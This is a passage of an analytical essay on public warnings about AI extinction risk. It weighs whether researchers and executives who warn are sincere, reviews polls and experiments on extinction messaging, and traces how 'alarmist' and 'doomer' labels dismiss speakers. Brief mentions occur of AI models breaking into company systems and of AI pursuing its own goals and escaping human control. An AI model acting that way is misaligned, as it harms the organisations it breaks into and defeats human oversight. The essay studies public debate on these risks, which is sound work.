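Accused of marketing, Coxon replied that he had given up the shares he would have profited from. He left Anthropic after about four months, and employees there have to stay for six months before they can keep their equity. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Forlini, despite her other criticisms, thought this showed that he meant what he said.

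Coxon's resignation is fairly good evidence that he was not acting only for money, because he could have stayed until November, collected his shares and posted the same warning then. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already received their stock. The value of the shares Coxon gave up does not seem to be public, so it is hard to say exactly how strong this evidence is.

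The reply omits that Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI and that the company was preparing to sell shares at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion. He may gain from his warning if frightening statements make AI companies more valuable. But if they lead to strict regulation or frighten investors away, he was risking his own money by criticising the company.

Giving up equity also does not rebut Goertzel's charge. A committed campaigner might gladly give up a fortune to spread his message, and people have sacrificed more for beliefs that turned out to be false. Goertzel reports that Coxon hopes to do work like that of the group behind *AI 2027*, so the attention he received may help him in his next career.

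### How well the marketing explanation fits

The speakers had different things to gain and lose, so one explanation is unlikely to fit them all. The table lists the more obvious possibilities, some of which are guesses because the speakers' full finances and private plans are not public.

| Speaker | What he might gain by warning | What it might cost him |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, who resigned | Attention, a career in advocacy, a higher price for his OpenAI equity | His job, his Anthropic equity, future work at AI companies |
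| Evan Hubinger, who stayed | More support for alignment research, a higher price for any Anthropic shares he holds | His standing with an employer he had publicly embarrassed |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | A more valuable company, a reputation for candour, rules that burden rivals | Stricter regulation, slower development, public hostility |

Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's behaviour. He accused two companies of recklessness and urged their researchers to demand different conditions, which was unlikely to raise the companies' value. Goertzel's account weakens the explanation further, because if Coxon feared AI before he worked for an AI company, he did not invent the fear to sell shares. Critics sometimes accused him of being both a marketer and a secret believer, although each accusation makes the other less plausible.

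Hubinger's case is harder to judge because he kept his job and may own shares. But an employee trying to impress investors would have had little reason to add that the company had no plan for controlling its future products. He and Marks both work on safety, which tends to attract people who are already worried about AI, so their agreement with Coxon is less independent than agreement among three randomly chosen employees would be.

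It is most reasonable to be suspicious of Amodei, who has the most to gain from a high valuation and gave up far less by agreeing with Coxon than Coxon did by resigning. Anthropic also kept building AI. But Amodei had issued similar warnings for years, and in 2025 he estimated a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Slowing down could hurt his company a great deal, though a slowdown that applied to every company might also protect Anthropic's position near the front. Readers cannot tell from his words alone which of these considerations mattered more to him.

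The AI companies' reaction is also evidence against a planned campaign. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes them as in "full panic" over the public's dislike of AI and data centres, and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop them before the November elections. Within two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risks frightening and said guardrails were necessary. This is only modest evidence, because a marketing campaign can backfire, and executives might have hoped to impress investors without alarming voters.

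Concern about extinction also predates the planned share sales. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, the typical respondent gave 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. Many of those researchers had no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI, so the hope of selling shares does not explain their answers, though they could still have been mistaken.

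None of this disproves Serazio's argument, since a sincere warning can still help to sell a product. To test it, researchers would need to find out whether investors or customers value AI companies more after hearing that the companies' products might kill everyone. No such study seems to exist, and Anthropic had no public share price in early September that could have shown an effect. Even if the warnings did raise its value, they could still be true, just as a fire-alarm company can profit from warnings about real fires.

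### What polls found before and after the warnings

Many Americans already thought AI might destroy humanity before Coxon became known. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in which a majority thought so. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. Two later polls came from Politico, reported in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, and from Quinnipiac University Poll, reported in its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

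| Poll | Date | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| *The Argument* | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico | September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI ends humanity? | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
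| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The jump from 27% to 73% in the last three rows probably reflects differences in the questions and samples, not a sudden change in opinion. If the rows showed a trend, fear would also have halved between October 2025 and June 2026. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be concerned that AI *could* threaten survival, and can reasonably call a 5% chance of it a moderate risk. Two people may also both say they are "concerned" when one thinks the event is fairly likely and the other thinks only that it would be terrible.

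A question that YouGov repeated is more useful. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. AI and politics also changed over those three years, so the comparison cannot show how much of the rise among liberals was due to Coxon.

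Other polls suggest the size of the political gap depends on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll taken from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Conservatives may often accept that the danger exists but consider it less urgent. They may also have responded to President Trump, who opposed slowing AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China.

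Americans in both parties supported more caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 8 October 2026) describes a poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

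### Fear of AI and trust in the people who warn about it

The Quinnipiac results show why such fear is a poor measure of trust. While 73% of Americans surveyed were concerned about human survival, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Because these figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of respondents must have shared the concern that some of those leaders had expressed and also distrusted the leaders.

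People can reach this combination in several ways. Some may have become afraid because AI models broke into companies' systems, rather than because of anyone's opinion. Others may think the danger is real because they distrust the people in charge. In the same poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Many people who worry about survival may therefore have a different danger in mind than Hubinger does.

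Distrust of AI companies was also widespread before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Quinnipiac's figure of 24% was for leaders of AI companies, while Gallup asked about businesses in general, so the difference does not show a further fall.

Politico's pollsters came closest to asking whether the warnings were sincere. Of the more than 2,000 adults they surveyed, 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Landymore concludes that most people believe the leaders' warnings. The result suggests that outright cynicism was a minority view, but some of the other 74% may have been unsure, and others may have thought the leaders sincere but wrong. There is no matching figure from before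 September, so it is unclear whether suspicion had grown.

The question was also about AI leaders, whom people may judge differently from a junior researcher who has just resigned. A listener could think that Amodei was advertising and that Coxon was telling the truth, perhaps because Coxon had criticised Amodei's company. No pollster seems to have asked about Coxon's or Hubinger's honesty and competence. Even a high score for Coxon would be hard to interpret without a comparison. People might trust him because he gave up his equity, because they already disliked AI companies, or because they already agreed with him.

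## How the word "alarmist" is used to dismiss a speaker

People often get the idea that a speaker is alarmist from a critic, sometimes before they have heard the warning. To support the charge, the critic would have to show roughly how large the danger is. A critic who just uses the word skips that step and shifts the audience's attention from whether the warning is true to what kind of person would give it.

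Calling a speaker alarmist can weaken a warning without offering any evidence about the danger. In the earlier updating example, a warning raised a listener's belief in a danger from 5% to about 12%. If a critic has already lowered her trust in the speaker from 70% to 40%, the same warning raises her belief only to about 7%. If he has convinced her that the speaker always warns, her belief stays at 5%.

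Calling a speaker "alarmist" can also pass for ordinary caution about their claims. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes the hypothesis that a personal attack seems less unreasonable when it resembles a legitimate question about the speaker's authority. The word "alarmist" sounds like an answer to the legitimate question of whether an expert is exaggerating.

### "Alarmist" in the climate debate

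The label "alarmist" is about as old as public debate on global warming. Nerlich (2013), in *Moderation impossible?*, searched major newspapers and found what seems to be its first use about climate change in the *Christian Science Monitor* in 1980. It first appeared in a headline in 1989, when the climatologist James Hansen titled a *Washington Post* article "I'm not being an alarmist about the greenhouse effect". The article was a reply to the climatologist Patrick Michaels, who had written of a "climate of fear". Nerlich also found a similar dispute from around 1972 over *The Limits to Growth*, a report that used computer models to warn of economic and environmental collapse.

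By 2007 Australia's prime minister and environment minister were both using the word "alarmist" to dismiss mainstream accounts of climate impacts. Some scientists had similar complaints, including the British climate scientist Mike Hulme, who had written in 2006 that campaigners and politicians were using words that science did not support. In *The new climate discourse*, Risbey (2008) tested that complaint by checking whether the everyday meaning of each disputed word fitted the published research.

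| Word | What Risbey asked | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | How bad would it be to lose the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which would raise the sea by about 7 and 5 metres? | Catastrophic if it takes a few centuries, ambiguous if it takes thousands of years |
| Rapid | Does the climate change at least as fast as people and species can respond? | Yes for water supplies and many species, less so for farmers who can switch crops |
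| Urgent | Is the time left before large-scale melting becomes unavoidable close to the time needed to cut emissions? | Yes |
| Irreversible | Would the Greenland ice sheet grow back once it had melted? | Not for thousands of years |
| Worse than previously thought | Are the main measurements above earlier forecasts? | Yes for sea level and emissions, no for the warming expected from a given amount of carbon dioxide |
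| Chaotic | Would the effects disrupt social order? | Possibly, though the word is somewhat exaggerated |

Risbey concluded that the words were broadly consistent with the science and that the discourse was alarming rather than alarmist. He acknowledged that the method relied on his own judgement, and he told readers at the start that he already thought the situation alarming. Another weakness is that a word can fit a possible outcome without fitting the likely one. He accepted "catastrophic" mainly because the ice sheets might collapse within centuries. His most useful observation is that scientists often object to "catastrophic" as a value judgement, but few object when a colleague calls an impact "moderate", which is also a value judgement.

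Accusations of alarmism became more common as the political stakes rose. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) examined 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. People who knew the subject sorted about 87,000 paragraphs by the claim each one made, and a computer model trained on these sorted about 4.6 million more. In the early 2000s the think tanks focused on casting doubt on the evidence. From 2005 they increasingly accused scientists, campaigners, journalists and politicians of alarmism, bias, hypocrisy, conspiracy and corruption.

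These accusations first peaked in 2006 and 2007, around the release of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and reached their highest level in late 2009 and early 2010, after someone leaked climate scientists' emails shortly before a UN summit. Nerlich found that newspapers' use of "alarmist" and "alarmism" peaked at about the same times. However, Coan and colleagues counted alarmism together with the other accusations, so their figures don't show how often it was the main charge.

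*Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to speeches in the US Congress. Accusations of climate alarmism jumped in 2009, while Congress was considering a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. Complaints about the cost of climate policy were much more common, making up over a third of all contrarian claims. Politicians seem to have used the "alarmist" label mostly to supplement arguments about money.

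Despite the timing, the accusations may have been sincere, because a popular film about climate disaster also gave critics more to react to. Opponents of climate policy are also not the only people who use the word. An article on RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, used the heading "Alarmism, doomism and Roger Hallam" for a passage on activists who accept climate science but misuse it.

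### "Doomer" in the AI debate

Some people, including powerful ones, use "doomer" in a similar way in arguments about AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him one (Fortune, 2025). He objected particularly to critics who add that he wants to slow things down. The label can therefore refer to a policy preference as well as a belief about danger.

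In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His post, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), used the label "doomer" but also made an argument. He said the doomers had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he also admitted that this could change.

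Sacks's observations were relevant to that prediction, but many people fear AI for reasons that don't depend on it. Several companies could each build a dangerous system, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic gave competition as a reason companies keep building despite their fears. Sacks treated one forecast as the view of all "doomers", so its apparent failure counted against people who had not made it.

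*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his next charge, that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors linked to effective altruism had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a few wealthy donors. That much money deserves scrutiny, but his evidence that it had changed public opinion was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much.

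Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. He also said that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, President Donald Trump joined the attacks. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and grouped them with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into Russian interference. Trump also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. Listeners usually find speakers more sincere when they argue against their own interests, but Trump treated the executives' support for regulation as grounds for suspicion.

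A week later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday and that leaders who warned of one must have ulterior motives, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he soon also called such predictions "hurtful". Huang sells the chips AI companies depend on, so anyone who judges warnings by the speaker's motives would have to discount his reassurance too.

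For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified in them dozens of accounts and nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Each line of attack became more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, though some busy ones had no known ties and a few were on the left. Johnston sides with the people under attack. He found the posts by searching for hostile terms, so his figures don't show how common the attacks were on X as a whole. A message with well over 100 million views would also have provoked many replies without any coordination.

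### Do personal attacks work?

The best evidence comes from experiments in which people rated claims by invented scientists. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American students a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims stood alone, and others came with a sentence that criticised the research, the scientist or both. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of criticised claims with the average for the same claim on its own. They then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 US states.

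| What participants read about the scientist or the research | Change among students | Change among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| He fabricated data for this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| He fabricated data for an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| He had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| His degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
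| Other researchers considered him sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Telling people that a company had paid the scientist lowered belief in his claim about as much as telling them that his study was flawed. The differences among the first four rows and the small falls in the last two could be due to chance. Fabrication in an earlier study lowered belief as much as fabrication in the study under discussion, which is some of the clearest evidence that a reputation for dishonesty can spread from one claim to another.

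Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on honesty and goodwill do more harm than attacks on ability. If so, the effect of "alarmist" would depend on how listeners understand it. Those who think it means that a speaker has poor judgement might hardly react, while those who think it means that she exaggerates for money might stop believing her. That would help explain why Sacks and Huang added a claim about funding or motives.

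The accusations in the experiment differed in strength as well as in kind, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. An ethics committee had found the fabrication, and the consultant had taken the company's money for more than eight years. The charge of sloppiness rested only on the opinion of unnamed colleagues. A detailed, well-sourced charge of incompetence might have been more effective, and a vague hint about motives less so. Participants also had no prior opinion of the claims, and they rated the claims rather than the scientists.

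None of the invented scientists was called an alarmist, and published tests of the word's effect are hard to find. A simple experiment could measure it. Participants would all read the same warning, then read a critic who calls the speaker an alarmist, a critic who disputes the evidence, or no critic at all. They would then rate the danger, the speaker, and a later claim by the same speaker on another subject.

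### A study that changed in the retelling

Critics can also attach the label to research that did not use it. In her 2021 commentary, *New Report Reveals Media's Climate Alarmism Irks Readers*, Hoffman wrote that Feldman and Hart had found alarmist phrasing makes people "less engaged in environmental advocacy". A few lines later she quoted the study's summary, including its statement that terminology had no effect on engagement.

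The mistake could have come from the summary's next sentence, which gives the more discouraging results for stories about climate impacts. Hoffman seems to have applied those results, which concerned the stories' subject matter, to the words "crisis" and "emergency". She also cited a poll on Americans' reluctance to pay higher energy bills, but it dated from January 2019, four months before the *Guardian* announced its new vocabulary. She gave no evidence that wording had affected the answers.

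When she says that "alarmist phrasing" puts people off, she also implies that the phrasing exaggerates. Feldman and Hart tested how readers react to the phrase "climate emergency", but not whether there is one.

### When the charge is fair

Some speakers do exaggerate, and "alarmist" is a fair word for those who claim more than the evidence supports, for instance by presenting the worst case as the expected one. It is also fair for those who hide how uncertain a forecast is, or who keep making new forecasts without admitting that earlier ones failed. In each case a critic can point to a particular statement and say what is wrong with it. Bleak content, a frightened tone, or a single mistake that the speaker acknowledges is not enough to justify the word.

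Critics have a good example in Peter Wadhams, a British sea-ice researcher. According to a column in the Daily Friend, a South African opinion site, he predicted in 2012 that the Arctic would be free of summer ice by 2015 or 2016, in 2014 that it would be ice-free by 2020, and in 2016 that it would be ice-free that year. None of these predictions came true.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, objected that forecasts like Wadhams's simply extended a curve, had no physical basis and expressed far too much confidence. Wadhams therefore went beyond the evidence and understated the uncertainty. The column does not discuss how he explained each new date, so it does not show whether he also failed to admit his mistakes. The charge of alarmism is fair for those forecasts but not for the colleagues who, like Schmidt, criticised them, although the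 column uses Wadhams as evidence against "climate change alarmists" in general.

The same tests give a different result for Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He gave a probability, so he did not hide the uncertainty, and that decade has barely begun, so he has no failed prediction to acknowledge. It is harder to say whether he went beyond the evidence, because nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases and it must rest largely on judgement. A critic can fairly ask him how he reached it. But to show that he exaggerates, the critic would need an argument for a lower number, and machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically gave figures of 5% or 10% for similar outcomes.

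Reassurance can fail these tests too. Huang's "0% chance" leaves no room for uncertainty, and he would need extraordinary evidence to rule out an event that many researchers in his own industry consider possible.

### Speakers who fear the label

Accusations of alarmism may also affect what speakers are willing to say. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* found that climate scientists described criticism from politicians, the media and people who deny climate change as "relentless", and that some coped through "graveyard humour". Scientists who want to avoid such criticism might choose milder words or leave out their most worrying results.

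In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen argued that scientists were too hesitant to warn the public that ice sheets might break up quickly. He suggested that scientists who cry wolf suffer for it soon, while the consequences of staying quiet about a slow disaster come later. He recalled that when the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, researchers who thought his paper alarmist seemed more authoritative than he did.

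Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) proposed that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argued that a professional norm of restraint leads many scientists to be "cautious rather than alarmist". This bias doesn't require outside pressure. Even a researcher who has never been attacked might check a shocking result more often than a dull one, because dramatic findings look unprofessional.

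Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) put more blame on critics, arguing in *Seepage* that contrarian claims had affected how scientists themselves talked about the climate. One mechanism they proposed is stereotype threat, in which people change their behaviour to avoid confirming a negative stereotype. Scientists who know that others see them as alarmists may therefore play down the danger. Their main example was the supposed "pause" in global warming after 1998. Contrarians had promoted the idea, and many climate scientists then used the term in their own papers, although long-term warming had not stopped.

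The example is open to dispute. In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016) argued that warming really had slowed for a time and that the reasons were worth studying. If they are right, scientists could have written about the slowdown out of ordinary curiosity. The research on reticence also comes from a small group. Naomi Oreskes co-wrote both of the last two papers supporting it, and Risbey co-wrote *Seepage* with her.

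Schmidt was unconvinced by Hansen and by Brysse and colleagues. He thought their examples showed a preference for results that scientists can calculate, rather than a fear of drama. Early forecasts of sea-level rise, for instance, left out some movements of the ice sheets because models could not yet represent them. He also pointed to scientists, including Wadhams, who had made dramatic predictions without hesitation. And he noticed that people can use the charge of reticence to ignore any scientist who doubts an exciting doomsday theory. Calling a scientist too timid to tell the truth dismisses her in the same way as calling her an alarmist.

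A fellow climate scientist, commenting on Schmidt's article as "stefan", replied that people like Wadhams are exceptions. He wrote that scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule from colleagues, public attacks and a loss of credibility, so staying near the middle is safer. He added that reports written by consensus tend towards what everyone can accept.

All of these explanations predict understated forecasts, so a forecast that proved too low cannot show which is correct. Researchers could help distinguish them by asking scientists anonymously for their estimates of the worst plausible outcomes and comparing the answers with what they publish. If the private estimates were consistently worse, fear of the label would be a likelier explanation. In the AI debate, the label has not silenced its best-known targets. Amodei kept giving warnings after 2025 even though the label angered him,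 but people who kept quiet to avoid it would be much harder to find.

### What reassurance cost in L'Aquila

Officials determined to prevent alarm can make a worse mistake than the person they want to discredit. By early 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon gas. Seismologists had good reason to reject his method. In late March he warned of an earthquake in the nearby town of Sulmona that did not come, and the authorities reported him for spreading alarm.

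The head of Italy's civil protection agency then sent a group of leading experts to L'Aquila. In a phone call that investigators recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public and silence "imbeciles". On 31 March the experts discussed the tremors for about an hour and agreed that a major earthquake was unlikely, though they could not rule one out. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, the agency's deputy head, had already told a television reporter that there was no danger because the small tremors were releasing energy, reasoning that seismologists do not accept. He also agreed with the reporter's suggestion that people should relax with a glass of wine.

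On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Many residents usually went outside after a tremor, but relatives of the dead testified that some families had stayed in bed that night because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

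The earthquake did not show that Giuliani's method worked, and the experts were right that a large earthquake was unlikely. A series of small tremors raises the chance of a large earthquake for a while, but usually ends without one. The officials could have rejected Giuliani's prediction without telling anyone that the city was safe, by explaining this and advising residents to keep going outside when the ground shook.

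## What tests of AI extinction messages have found

Since late 2022, academics, think tanks and campaign groups have tested how people react to arguments, news stories and talks about extinction risk from AI. The messages usually make people rate the danger somewhat higher. They do worse when people have to choose between them and messages about jobs or children, and most people who think AI is likely to end humanity do not count it among their main political issues. None of these tests measured whether a warning changed trust in the person who gave it, so they provide little evidence about whether warning of extinction makes a speaker seem alarmist.

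### Extinction headlines and present harms

The largest test, and one of the few with a proper control group, is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

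People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points was less certain.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They found little sign of this. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment showed no such drop, and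 its participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

Distraction could still occur where surveys of individuals don't measure it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to research funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. Survey respondents can worry about several dangers at once, but a minister with time for only one AI bill may have to choose between them.

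### Before and after a message

Most other tests asked the same people about the danger before and after a message, with no control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, ran one of the earliest. Its report, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, covers 500 American and Dutch participants who each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

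Some of that rise may be politeness, since people who answer the same question again right after reading an alarming article can guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. The group also reported that awareness increased in an average of 40% of participants. This measure counted a rise as a success but a fall as no effect, so random changes of mind would have made the messages look more effective.

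In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little effect. To check that a single reading session could change people's views, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. The 97 people in the analysis had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society after reading it. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though the questions about testing differed before and after, which may explain part of the change. The result was inconclusive on whether the packet changed views about humans losing control of AI. It therefore seems to have made people more negative about AI in general without clearly convincing them of the danger most closely tied to extinction.

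### Arguments with and without a reply

Counterarguments may easily cancel the effect of a short argument. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

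*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, includes the argument that people will build highly competent systems with their own goals, fail to work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and therefore lose control of the future. It also lists a counterargument to this, that AI may not tend to have bad goals.

In the first round, where participants also saw the counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, with 20% of people raising their estimates and 15% lowering them. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap that large would have appeared about 6% of the time.

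AI Impacts had also included a dummy argument, presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity, whose only content was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. This is a reason to be wary of tests that rely on asking people which message they find compelling.

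The argument from expert opinion did worst. It told participants that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. A commenter on the survey suggested that some participants may have moved towards the experts' number. Those people would have lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts, so a fall in belief after a warning does not always mean that the warning lacked credibility.

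### A book talk at Harvard

A longer event with a live speaker had a larger effect than AI Impacts' short arguments, though on a very unusual audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares studied the effect of their own event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), analysing the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after it.

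The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Participants chose between seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants gave the same answer both times. Participants were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates.

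| How much they had heard about the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their views most, perhaps simply because the arguments were new to them. Only two of the ten experts changed their minds, and both became less worried, but two people are far too few to show that experts find the case weak.

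People who attend a weekday evening talk by the author of a book with that title are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second. If people who disliked the talk were less likely to answer the second survey, the results would overstate its effect.

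The Harvard audience and the participants in AI Impacts' first round both encountered counterarguments, yet the Harvard audience's estimates went up. Soares was there to answer the objections, whereas the survey participants read them without a reply. That could explain the difference, but so could the length of the event or who chose to attend.

### Extinction against jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages about extinction with messages on other themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They consider the extinction risk real and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail.

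The survey tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Existential risk received the lowest average score, while jobs and children received the highest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

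This method only ranks the themes against each other, so it can't show how many of the 18 messages persuaded people, if any. There was no control group, and respondents only predicted what would move them. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme might therefore lead to fewer petitions than its score suggests.

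Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. A simpler possibility is that respondents thought extinction less likely than job losses, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought it less likely than immediate harms in general.

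Their paper also argued that extinction warnings had failed to hold public interest, citing the very few searches for "AI extinction". The huge audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation posts less than a year later weakens that argument but does not affect the ranking, since a message can attract a lot of attention and still be a poor way to get people to contact their representatives.

### What makes catastrophe seem plausible

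In the summer of 2026, an account of something that had already happened seemed to persuade doubtful listeners more than the names of worried famous people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The company does not name a sponsor or give the number of participants in its summary.

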